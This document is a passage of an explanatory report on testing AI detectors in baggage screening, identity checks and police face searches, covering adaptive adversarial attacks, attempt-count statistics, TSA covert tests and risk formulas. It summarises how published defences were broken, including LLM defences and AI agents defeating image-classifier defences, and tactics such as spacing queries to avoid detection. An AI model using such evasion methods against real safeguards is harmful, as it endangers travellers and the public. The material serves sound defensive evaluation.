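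Researchers used a driving simulator to hold the weather, light and camera position constant. They tested 23 published attacks on 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations. The targets were vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs seen by ordinary cameras, so the results do not carry over to X-ray images. A simulator also omits anything its makers did not think to model.

The experiment's design is still useful for baggage. Lian and colleagues compared each attack with a clean version of the scene and with a version containing random noise. Testers could adapt this for a bag detector by scanning a bag as it is, then with a harmless object added, then with the attack object. If the harmless object lowers the detector's score almost as much as the attack object, the drop is mostly due to clutter. The testers should also repack the bag between scans to allow for shifting contents.

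Testers should use machines in use at airports as well as a new one in a laboratory. DHS OIG's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) describes an earlier audit of checked baggage screening, which found that TSA could not independently determine whether its installed explosives detectors still met the required detection standard, and had no process to find out why equipment had failed a test. A scanner that has drifted out of adjustment may be easier to fool than the one the manufacturer submitted for approval.

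Tests with the sensor cannot show what officers will do when they see the image or when the software raises no alarm.

### Testing the whole operation with staff

The agency needs covert tests to measure how well officers normally screen, because officers who expect a test look harder. TSA learned this in 2015, when a contractor repeated tests that airport staff had been running and the screeners did worse. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated the screeners' performance, partly because airports had trouble keeping the tests secret.

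GAO's auditors later saw how this happens. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, an officer said screeners often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. By then, TSA had begun sending teams from headquarters to repeat some of the airports' tests. In three consecutive six-month periods, these teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the airports' own testers did, and the gap exceeded the limit TSA had set for reliable results. The two sets of results agreed for checked baggage, perhaps because the officers who screen it never see who brought the bag.

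The more careful of TSA's two offices told an airport's security director about a test only shortly before it began. Its teams tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after one round, because word of a test spreads quickly. Leaks can also come from higher in the agency. Defense Daily reported that TSA officials compromised the inspector general's covert tests of airport access controls in 2006 by passing on the methods and a description of one tester.

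A covert test measures the most important result, whether the item got through, but reveals little about why. TSA's testers had to assign each failure a root cause: the officer did not know the procedure, performed it badly or did not take it seriously enough. GAO watched testers from headquarters choose the same cause for most failures, and the testers said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. All three causes concern the officer, so a test of an AI-assisted checkpoint needs at least one more, that the software raised no alarm. The testers should record separately whether the software flagged the bag, whether the officer studied the image and whether anyone opened the bag.

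The test also needs a comparison group. Suppose that 30% of 200 bags prepared to fool the software get through, and so do 28% of 200 bags containing the same item without the preparation. The screening misses too many bags, but the attack has added almost nothing to the problem. With these sample sizes, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points either way, so the testers could not tell whether the preparation made bags more or less likely to get through.

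### Adaptive testing

In a fixed test, the tester runs a standard set of attacks that already existed when the developer built the defence. In an adaptive test, the tester studies how the defence works and then designs an attack to defeat it. A real attacker with enough time will do the same, and many defences that pass fixed tests fail adaptive ones.

The classic example is defensive distillation, a way of training a neural network on the confidence scores of another network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that its inventors used it to cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Like RAND's attacks, these relied on the model's response to slight changes in each pixel. Distillation reduced that response by a factor of up to 10^30, making it too small to guide the attack, but images that could fool the network still existed. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and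 David Wagner calculated the response from an earlier stage of the network's output, where it was still usable, and fooled distilled networks every time they tried.

Other developers made the same mistake. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding this signal. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Developers then began to run adaptive tests on their own defences, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues got past 13 defences whose developers had all tried to break them with adaptive tests. A developer wants the attack to fail and may stop looking for a better one once it does, which is a good reason to have someone else test the defence.

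More recent results are similar. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 language model defences it tested. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12. Those defences protect chatbots and AI agents rather than scanners, but in *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents broke 37% of real-world defences for image classifiers. The defences tested in X-Adv have not faced an attacker who adapted to them, so their scores are probably too optimistic.

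An adaptive tester of a bag detector or a face system would start with the defence's code and a description of how it works, and identify what the defence relies on. If the defence filters out a certain kind of pattern, the tester looks for an attack that works without it. If the defence flags repeated, similar queries, the tester spaces them out, as Eykholt and colleagues did by adding harmless queries.

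Two checks help to show whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor. The tester can gradually relax the limits on how much the attack may change the image. An attack that may change the entire image should always succeed, so one that still fails is faulty. The tester can also try attacks developed on a stand-in model. If these work better than attacks with full access to the real model, the defence is probably hiding the signal that full-access attacks rely on.

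An adaptive test never proves that a system is secure. If a team of three finds no weakness in a month, a better team might still find one in a week. The result is much more informative if the testers report how much time and computing power they used.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts with one type of attack and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the true success rate were any higher than that, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in 20, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts:

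| Attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An upper bound of 1% may still be too high. If an attack succeeded 1% of the time, a group that sent ten people with prepared bags would have almost a 10% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

The attempts must also be independent. If testers prepare ten bags and scan each one 30 times, the 300 scans are not independent, because another scan of the same bag will usually give the same answer. The bound for a newly prepared bag is therefore closer to 26%, the figure for ten attempts, than to 1%, the figure for 300.

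The bound applies only to the type of attack that the testers used. If 300 attempts with printed photographs all fail, the result doesn't show how often a mask would succeed. Statistics can account for chance variation among attacks of one type, but not for a method that nobody tried.

Mixing types of attack in one test can hide a type that works, and it leaves few attempts for each type. Suppose the testers spread 300 attempts evenly over 30 types, and one type succeeds all ten times while the others always fail. The average success rate is only 3.3%, but an attacker who finds the type that works will succeed every time. With only ten attempts each, even the 29 types that always failed have an upper bound of 26% on their success rates. The testers would need 9,000 attempts to bring the bound for every type down to 1%. This is feasible on a computer but hardly at a checkpoint, so the agency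 should use its physical tests on the few types that worked best against the model alone.

Showing that a system is bad takes far fewer attempts than showing that it is good. In 2015 airport screeners failed to detect prohibited items in 67 of 70 covert tests by the inspector general, according to National Law Review's *Homeland Security IG Testifies Before Congressional Committee* (2015). If the tests were independent, the 95% range for the true miss rate runs from about 88% to 99%, which is too high to blame on bad luck. But the result applies only to what the testers tried. TSA's head at the time, Neffenger (2015), told Congress that the tests had covered one segment of aviation security rather than the entire system. That was a fair point about scope, but it doesn't change the miss rate for the segment tested.

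A larger sample does not correct a biased test. GAO's comparison of TSA's test teams drew on about 12,000 covert tests from 2017 alone, yet the airports' own checkpoint results were still unreliable. The office with the better testing process chose airports at random so that its results would apply to similar airports. It also decided before testing which results to exclude, such as those from officers who had already faced the same item, so that nobody could drop unwelcome results later.

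### The covert tests of 2025 and the dispute over their results

In 2025 the inspector general's investigators again tried to get simulated threats past airport screeners. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that they raised serious concerns and questioned whether TSA's technology could handle a July rule change that let passengers keep their shoes on. The tests covered screening as a whole, including the officers, equipment and procedures. There is no public sign that the investigators tried to mislead a detection algorithm, so the results are not evidence of attacks on AI.

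The dispute that followed was over who may see test results, a question that an agency testing its AI will also face. On 26 August 2025 Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent an urgent notice to Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. In September the department restricted a key finding, classified Top Secret, to 13 people: seven DHS employees, three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff and one official from the Executive Office of the President. CBS News reports that TSA's leaders, who would have to fix the problem, were not on the list.

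The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November. DHS had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to say whether it agreed and what it would do. It missed the deadline and did not answer the inspector general's letters in December, February and March.

Noem gave the Senate a different account on 3 March. She testified that DHS had already implemented every recommendation, that the report contained "flawed data" and that nothing prevented the inspector general from briefing Congress, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Questions Noem at DHS Oversight Hearing*. The next day Cuffari wrote to TSA that his office had received no written or oral evidence of any action on the recommendations. Axios' *Republicans grill Noem over her management of DHS* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Chuck Grassley, was also concerned that Cuffari could not speak to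 some committees, though he otherwise praised the department.

TSA may have made changes without documenting them. In a letter to Ha Nguyen McNeill, TSA's acting head, Duckworth wrote that McNeill had testified to reading the final report in November and agreeing with it. That testimony is hard to reconcile with CBS News' account, unless McNeill read a version without the restricted finding. Duckworth also wrote, more than seven months after the urgent notice, that TSA had still not filed its response. Nobody outside the government could tell whether the weakness remained.

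Cuffari was in a separate dispute with DHS over access to its records. In a 2 March letter to Congress, released with one from Senator Gary Peters, Cuffari accused the department of systematic obstruction. For example, TSA had refused direct access to its Secure Flight passenger-screening database and supplied extracts that the auditors could not validate. The department's general counsel wanted more justification for such requests and suggested that Cuffari might be on a fishing expedition. By law, the secretary may withhold records on national security grounds but must give the inspector general written reasons, which the inspector general then reports to the President and Congress. Cuffari had never received such a notice.

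### What secrecy protects and what it costs

An attacker could use published detection rates for particular items or airports to choose what to carry and where. Secrecy may matter even more for AI, because an attack that works on a model could work on every machine that runs it until the manufacturer issues an update. Test methods should therefore stay secret, and so should any results detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the methods.

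People can fix a weakness only if they know what it is. Earlier practice allowed for this. The inspector general gave the 2015 results, which were classified Secret, to both DHS and the oversight committee, according to Roth's testimony to Congress in *TSA* (2015). DHS OIG's *Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) withheld the details of a later round but publicly named the weak areas (screener performance, equipment and procedures) and reported that the office had made eight recommendations. GAO published an edited version of its 2019 audit less than three months after the classified one.

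The 2025 finding may have been more dangerous than those, which could justify the Top Secret label. Keeping it from TSA's leaders is much harder to justify. The press reported the general nature of the problem anyway, so attackers could learn roughly where to look while the inspector general could not discuss a remedy with TSA.

Wider access would not have guaranteed a quick repair. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of the nine vulnerabilities that one of its offices had submitted to the agency's repair process since 2015. In some cases, TSA took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. An outside reviewer with a security clearance can at least notice such delays and ask about them. An agency that tests its AI should therefore give the full results to the operators, the manufacturer's repair team and a cleared reviewer who doesn't report to the official in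 charge of the system, and set a deadline for each correction. It should also publish the number of overdue corrections, even if it cannot disclose the weaknesses themselves.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day. Five events should trigger a new test:

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The new version may miss different items, and a defence may have stopped working | Tests of the model and with the sensor, then a smaller covert test |
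| New sensor | The model receives different images | Tests with the sensor, then a covert test |
| Changed threshold | Different scores now raise an alarm, and officers have more or fewer alarms to handle | A recount from saved scores, new adaptive attacks and, if the workload changes much, a covert test |
| New procedure | Officers or travellers do something different, even though the software is the same | The threat model, then a covert test |
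| Reported attack | The list of attack types was incomplete | The new attack and variations on it, at every stage |

If an agency changes a detector's threshold, testers who saved the score of every attack can count how many would have passed at the new setting without running new tests. This works if the detector has been made less sensitive. If it has been made more sensitive, the count may understate how many attacks could succeed, because testers who needed a score below 50 will have stopped when they reached 48, without finding out whether they could have reached 28.

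The rule on shoes shows why a new procedure belongs on the list. It changed what passengers wore through TSA's scanners, even though the scanners stayed the same. A covert trial at a few airports could have revealed any problem before the rule applied nationwide.

Even an unchanged system needs periodic retesting, because attack methods improve. An annual adaptive test seems a sensible minimum while AI agents are getting better at attacking systems so quickly.

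### What a test report must contain

A reader can judge a test only if the report includes:

- the exact version of the software, the sensor, the threshold and the dates of the test;
- the threat model, including what the attacker could control, knew and could learn from each attempt;
- the attack types the testers tried, and any they considered but left out;
- whether the testers adapted their attacks to the defences, what access they had, and how much time and computing they used;
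- the definition of a successful attack, and the pass mark chosen in advance;
- the number of attempts and successes for each attack type, with upper bounds, as the standard for presentation attacks already requires separate error rates;
- results for unaltered inputs and harmless alterations, including the false alarm rate;
- how the testers chose bags, people and sites, which results they excluded, and whether staff could have known about the test;
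- for covert tests, what the software did and what the officer did in each failure;
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and which weaknesses remain uncorrected.

The term "attack success rate" has more than one meaning. Lian and colleagues calculate it as the proportion by which an attack reduces a detector's score. If the score falls from 80 to 20, the attack success rate is 75%, regardless of what share of the items got through. To find that share, a reader needs the item counts at the threshold in use.

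An agency can publish most of its test results without helping an attacker by replacing the names of the attack types with letters and leaving out how the attacks work. If a table showed that type K succeeded in all ten attempts, a smuggler would not learn what type K is, but Congress and the public would see that the detector has a serious weakness. An average over all the types would hide that weakness.

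## Comparing the risks across missions

A test measures how often an attack fools a detector or gets a bag past a checkpoint. To compare missions, an agency also has to consider how often anyone would try the attack, how its staff would respond, and how much harm would follow. Baggage screening is the clearest example of how these factors combine.

Suppose that a detector misses 10% of the prohibited items in ordinary bags and 60% of those in bags with an attack object that works. Officers look at every image and catch half of the items that the detector misses. The checkpoint as a whole then misses 5% of items without the attack and 30% with it. (All these numbers are invented.)

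The 30% success rate is too high for a smuggler who has never had access to the detector. If an attack developed on a stand-in model transfers to the real detector 30% of the time and otherwise has no effect, the detector misses 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%, or 25%, of the items. Officers catch half of these, which leaves 12.5%. The added object may also look odd enough to make an officer open the bag. If this independently leads officers to find the threat 40% of the time, the success rate falls to 0.6 × 12.5%, or 7.5%.

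The result also depends on how much the officers catch without the software's help:

| | Officers catch 50% of what the detector misses | Officers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 9% |
| Attack always works and nobody notices the object | 30% | 54% |
| Attack transfers 30% of the time and the object leads to a find 40% of the time | 7.5% | 13.5% |

A working attack makes the detector six times as likely to miss an item, but under the more realistic assumptions it raises the smuggler's chance of success by only half. If the attack transferred to the detector less than about 13% of the time, the smuggler would have a better chance without the adversarial object.

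The less attentive checkpoint misses more items without an attack (9%) than the attentive one misses during an attack (7.5%). An agency with the less attentive checkpoint would probably gain more from improving its officers' searches than from making the detector harder to fool.

### How much officers catch

There is evidence for both the high and the low catch rate. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 99. A simulated explosives detector marked 48 of 64 bombs, and the screeners had up to 15 seconds to judge each image. Together, the screeners and the detector found 90% to 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. Even if the screeners accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the bombs that the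 detector missed.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, found that screeners relied so heavily on the detector that they missed most of the explosives it did not flag. The type of item may explain part of the difference, because the bombs in the later study were complete devices, and trained screeners are good at recognising the wires and detonators.

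The higher figure may also be optimistic for a real checkpoint. In the 2025 experiment, 24% of the images contained a prohibited item. At airports the share is about 2% to 4%, and nearly all of those are tests. People find fewer targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore project pictures of fake threats onto images of real bags, which also gives screeners feedback on their performance that they would otherwise lack, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

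An alarm can make officers less effective. When the simulated detector marked a harmless part of a bag that contained a knife, screeners missed more knives, with a difference of about 8 percentage points between the groups. The checkpoint example assumes that a suspicious object can only help the officers. That may be wrong if they inspect it on the screen, decide it is harmless and move on. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search.

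The officers' catch rate may also fall as the detector improves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students look for weapons with the help of a simulated detector. When the detector was right 70% of the time and gave a simple "danger" or "safe" message, the students and the detector together distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones about 70% better than the detector alone. When it was right 90% of the time, the gain was 11%. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a better detector leaves less for people to add. The sample was also very small, with six students per group.

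If officers do stop looking, ordinary tests could fail to reveal the problem. Suppose a new detector misses 5% of items in ordinary bags, down from 10%, but officers trust it so much that they catch 10% of what it misses instead of half. The overall miss rate improves slightly, from 5% to 4.5%. But if an attack made either detector miss 60% of items, the checkpoint would miss 54% of them with the new detector, compared with 30% before the upgrade.

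### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A success rate of 7.5% matters little if nobody ever makes the attempt. DHS has commonly divided risk into three parts: threat (the chance that someone attempts an attack), vulnerability (the chance that the attempt succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

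Suppose experts expect one attempt every five years, or 0.2 a year, and a successful attack would cost $500 million. With a success rate of 7.5%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.075 × $500 million, or $7.5 million a year. With the less attentive officers, the expected loss is $13.5 million a year. If the agency trusted these inputs, it could justify spending up to $6 million a year to keep its officers attentive.

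The method works well for floods. The threat is how often the river reaches a given height, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that height, and the consequence is the damage if it fails. Hydrologists can estimate the threat from decades of records, and it does not depend on which levee is weakest.

The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, found the department's models for natural hazards close to the state of the art. It described dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to organise information about terrorism, but called multiplying the three "not an adequate calculation tool" there because they depend on one another. When an agency strengthens one defence, vulnerability falls at that point, but attackers may go somewhere else, which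 changes the threat.

The terms can also be linked even if an attacker does not change plans. Suppose one checkpoint always misses 10% of threats and a successful attack there always does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units per attempt. A second checkpoint misses 2% of threats on quiet days, when a successful attack would do 10 units of harm, and 16% on busy days, when it would do 160. Its expected harm per attempt is therefore 0.2 units on quiet days and 25.6 on busy days. If half the days are busy, the average is 12.9 units, which makes the second checkpoint more dangerous than the first. Multiplying its average miss rate of 9% by its average harm of 85 units gives only 7.65, which would make it look safer.

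The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described limitations of the formula two years before the review, in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). A later exchange in the same journal drew on his paper to make the point that such correlations can reverse a ranking.

### Attackers choose their route

Suppose a smuggler can either try to fool the AI, which works 30% of the time, or hide the item by ordinary means, which works 12% of the time. The agency then improves its detector so that fooling the AI works only 5% of the time. A smuggler who knows the odds will switch to ordinary concealment, so their best chance of success falls from 30% to 12%, not to 5%. Spending more to make the AI harder to fool would not lower that chance any further.

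An analyst who treated the threat as fixed, with half of all smugglers using each route, would calculate that the average success rate falls from 21% to 8.5%. Both numbers are too low, because smugglers who knew the odds would all choose the route where they were more likely to succeed.

Real attackers know less than this and may have other reasons for choosing a method, such as cost or habit. Still, some evidence suggests they do switch methods. US airports introduced metal detectors and stricter passenger screening in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention measures, describes a review of five studies of this kind of screening. On average, hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time, while other attacks, such as bombings and hostage-takings, rose by about 6.8. The change in the total was not statistically significant.

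Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, likewise found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-takings. Their data must come from much the same years, so this is not independent confirmation. The other hostage-takings might have increased for unrelated reasons. A count of incidents also gives a hijacked airliner the same weight as a smaller attack, so the figures do not show that the screening was pointless.

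### The dispute over probabilities

Attackers can also investigate their options before choosing. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two possible attacks, A and B. Everyone believes that A would succeed 30% of the time and B 60%. A successful attack would kill a million people if there were no defense. The government can either concentrate on defending against B, which would save 900,000 lives if B succeeded, or divide its effort and save 800,000 whichever attack succeeded.

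A conventional analysis predicts B, because it is more likely to work, and recommends defending only against B. But suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would succeed. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then chooses B. Otherwise the attacker turns to A. The expected savings are:

- defending against B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives;
- dividing the effort: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

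Dividing the effort between A and B is better, even though the government's beliefs about them have not changed. If the attacker's research could shift the odds only slightly, defending against B alone would still be the better choice. The government therefore needs to know what an attacker could learn, as well as how likely each attack is to succeed.

Someone preparing a morphed photo can try it on other face recognition software before applying for a passport. A smuggler can test an object on a stand-in detector, but that reveals much less about the real one. An assessor who assumes both attackers are equally likely to target the AI ignores this difference.

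The article responded to Ezell and colleagues, who had defended expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for information that only the attacker has, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

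They are right about the logic, and the formula cannot be relied on to show where defences should go. Ezell's objection about scale is harder to dismiss. A toy example lists two attacks and gives the odds of each, but an agency using a more sophisticated method would still have to think of the attack routes and estimate how well each one works, often with the same experts and the same lack of data.

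Brown and Cox suggest a practical compromise that does not require predicting which route an attacker will take. The defender lists the probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. In the smuggling example, suppose the agency could spend the same money on better bag searches, which would cut the attacker's chance of success to 10% by the AI route and 9% by ordinary concealment. The attacker's best chance would then be 10%, compared with 12% after the improvement to the detector, so the searches are the safer choice even though they do less against the AI attack.

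The National Research Council recommended that DHS explore game theory and other models in which attackers respond to defences. It also described a simpler adjustment. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, had reduced the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10. This made the formulas depend less on guesses about attackers' intentions, which limits the harm from wrong guesses but also the benefit from accurate ones.

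### The three missions side by side

The same questions have very different answers for the three missions:

| | Baggage screening | Identity checks at airports and borders | Police face searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Get a prohibited item past the checkpoint | Travel under another identity | Avoid being identified, or have someone else blamed |
| Useful error | A miss | A false match, or a missed morph or fake | A false non-match, or a false match to someone else |
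| Tries and feedback | Few tries, each with a risk of arrest; a search is the only visible response | Unlimited practice on other software, few tries at a gate, and more in remote applications | Little control over when a search happens, and often no sign that it did |
| Human check | An officer sees the image but may rely on the absence of an alarm | An officer at a podium; at an automated gate, usually only after a rejection | An agent reviews candidates, but nobody reviews a person the search missed |
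| People harmed | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | The public, the person impersonated, and honest travellers whom the system rejects | People wrongly stopped or arrested, and victims of an offender who goes free |
| Time to discovery | Minutes if an officer finds the item; perhaps never if nobody uses it | Seconds for a failed impostor; up to ten years for a morph in a passport | Minutes to months for a false match; perhaps never for a missed one |
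| Strength of evidence | Physical attacks on researchers' own detectors; no public test of an airport's software or of CT | Known morphs and fraud with animated faces, plus many laboratory tests; frequency unknown | Documented ordinary errors; little evidence of deliberate attacks on the software |

The evidence of a threat is strongest for identity checks, because people outside laboratories have used both morphs and fabricated faces. But a successful attack on baggage screening could do more harm, because it could kill hundreds of people, while most impostors probably want to travel, work or avoid arrest.

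In police searches, most of the known harm comes from ordinary errors, so an assessor who recorded only deliberate attacks would miss it and give a low rating.

One success can do more harm the longer it goes undiscovered. A smuggler has to get past the checkpoint again for every new item, but an accomplice who gets a morph into a passport may let someone travel on it for ten years. At four crossings a year, that one success at the passport office allows up to 40 attempts at the border, each with a document signed by the issuing country.

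Discovering an attack also tends to take longer than repairing the system. Zhang and colleagues, who tested attacks for the US military, estimated that a defender could develop a response in days to weeks, install new software in hours and retrain staff in weeks. They could not estimate how long it would take to notice the attack, because that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. A passport office might be able to install a new morph detector overnight, but that ability is of little use until someone notices that the old one is failing.

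### Why one score would hide the differences

Many agencies would like to reduce the table to one number per mission so that they can rank the missions and divide the budget accordingly. To do this, they have to express a plane crash, a stolen identity and a wrongful arrest in the same unit.

Suppose that the expected loss from attacks on baggage screening is $7.5 million a year, as in the earlier example, and that errors in face searches lead to 1,000 wrongful detentions a year. If the agency counts each detention as a $1,000 loss, the total is $1 million and baggage screening looks far more urgent. If it counts each as a $20,000 loss, the total is $20 million and the order reverses. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about what an innocent person's liberty is worth, and readers can't see that judgement from the scores alone.

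A single score also leaves out whatever is hard to measure. The National Research Council found that none of the department's consequence analyses covered all the major effects of a terrorist attack. The department at first included national icons on its list of critical infrastructure but seemed to drop them over time because it was unclear how to measure the harm of losing one. An assessment could omit fear of a police stop for the same reason, since an agency has records of its equipment costs but not of people who stay at home to avoid being stopped.

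The committee concluded that combining widely different risks in one measure was impractical and "likely to be inaccurate or misleading". It recommended comparative analysis, in which an agency assesses each risk in its own terms and compares the results side by side. The committee was more optimistic about using one model to compare several ways of reducing risk to the same assets.

An official with one budget for several missions must judge how to weigh their risks against each other. The official can do this openly, without a common measure, by listing the number of expected deaths and the number of wrongful detentions separately. Two officials who disagree will then at least know whether they disagree about the facts or about how to weigh them. Within one mission, a single number is often good enough. For example, the smuggler's overall success rate is a fair way to choose between a new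 detector and more officers.

### Ranges and false precision

The 7.5% in the checkpoint example looks exact, but it depends on three assumptions that an agency may know only roughly. An assessor can vary each one while keeping the others fixed:

| Assumption | Original value | Plausible range | Smuggler's success rate | How to narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the attack transfers | 30% | 10–50% | 4.5–10.5% | Try objects built on stand-in models against the real detector |
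| Share of the detector's misses that officers catch | 50% | 10–70% | 4.5–13.5% | Run covert tests with items the detector misses |
| How often the object leads to a find | 40% | 20–60% | 5–10% | Run covert tests with attack objects |
| All three together | | | 1.8–25% | |

The officers' catch rate makes the most difference and is the largest uncertainty, so the agency should measure it first. Another month of test attacks on the detector's software would not reduce that uncertainty.

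The range for all three together assumes every guess is wrong in the same direction. An assessor might therefore report "about 7.5%, and possibly anywhere from 2% to 25%", and list the assumptions underneath. Giving both helps because the middle figure alone would be misleading and the range alone would not be very helpful.

The National Research Council described a DHS method that did neither. Experts scored the fences, gates, guards and other protection at a group of sites, and the method averaged their scores into an index. In an example with made-up data for part of Chicago, improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, and the presenters claimed "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee asked whether this meant 31% fewer deaths, 31% less damage or something else. It also pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the true index could be 63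 before the improvements and 55 after, so the sites might have become more vulnerable.

Even rough estimates may be missing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 17 official assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. None measured the level of risk by combining an event's likelihood with the harm it would do. The agencies had only 90 days to write them, and DHS's guidance did not cover all the necessary steps. GAO recommended better guidance, and DHS agreed, but as of February 2026 it did not expect to finish the update until 31 March 2027. These assessments did not cover checkpoints or face searches specifically, but they suggest that DHS has little practice in estimating AI risks of any kind.

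### Reporting expert judgement

Testing can narrow the range for vulnerability, but it can't show how many people will attempt an attack next year. An agency has to ask experts to estimate that number, and it should not present their estimates as measurements.

Averaging experts' estimates can hide the most useful information in them. Suppose that five experts put the chance of an attempt next year at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. The average is 7.8%, which is not close to any of the five estimates. The assessor should report all five and ask the fifth expert to explain the 30%. That expert may have misunderstood the question, or may have read an intelligence report that the others have not. If there is such a report, the other four should read it and answer again.

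The National Research Council recommended recording the assumptions behind each estimate, explaining how dissenting experts differ, and checking over time who turns out to be right. It found that DHS often chose experts based on who was available. The resulting turnover could help prevent bias, but it made written assumptions more important, because the next group would not otherwise know why the previous one had chosen a number.

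Predictions of rare events are hard to check because a forecaster who says every morning that nobody will attack the airport today will be right almost every day but will miss any attack that happens. Brown and Cox give an example from a US military research project to forecast international crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Simple models that relied mainly on what had happened in the previous period came close to both targets but missed every new outbreak of conflict.

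Brown and Cox cite research suggesting that experts' forecasts of what political leaders and combatants will do are slightly worse than random guesses. This is a reason to keep threat estimates separate from test results, so that a reader can replace a doubtful estimate without redoing the rest. The research is a weaker argument against asking an engineer how often an attack will transfer, because tests can soon show whether the engineer was right.

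An agency should also decide in advance what would make it revise an estimate. The National Research Council wanted documented thresholds for adding a new kind of attack to the department's models, for example when a group gains new capabilities or a new technology creates a weakness. A threshold for baggage screening could be the first successful physical attack on a CT detector, and one for police searches could be the first confirmed case of someone altering a gallery record to mislead an agent.
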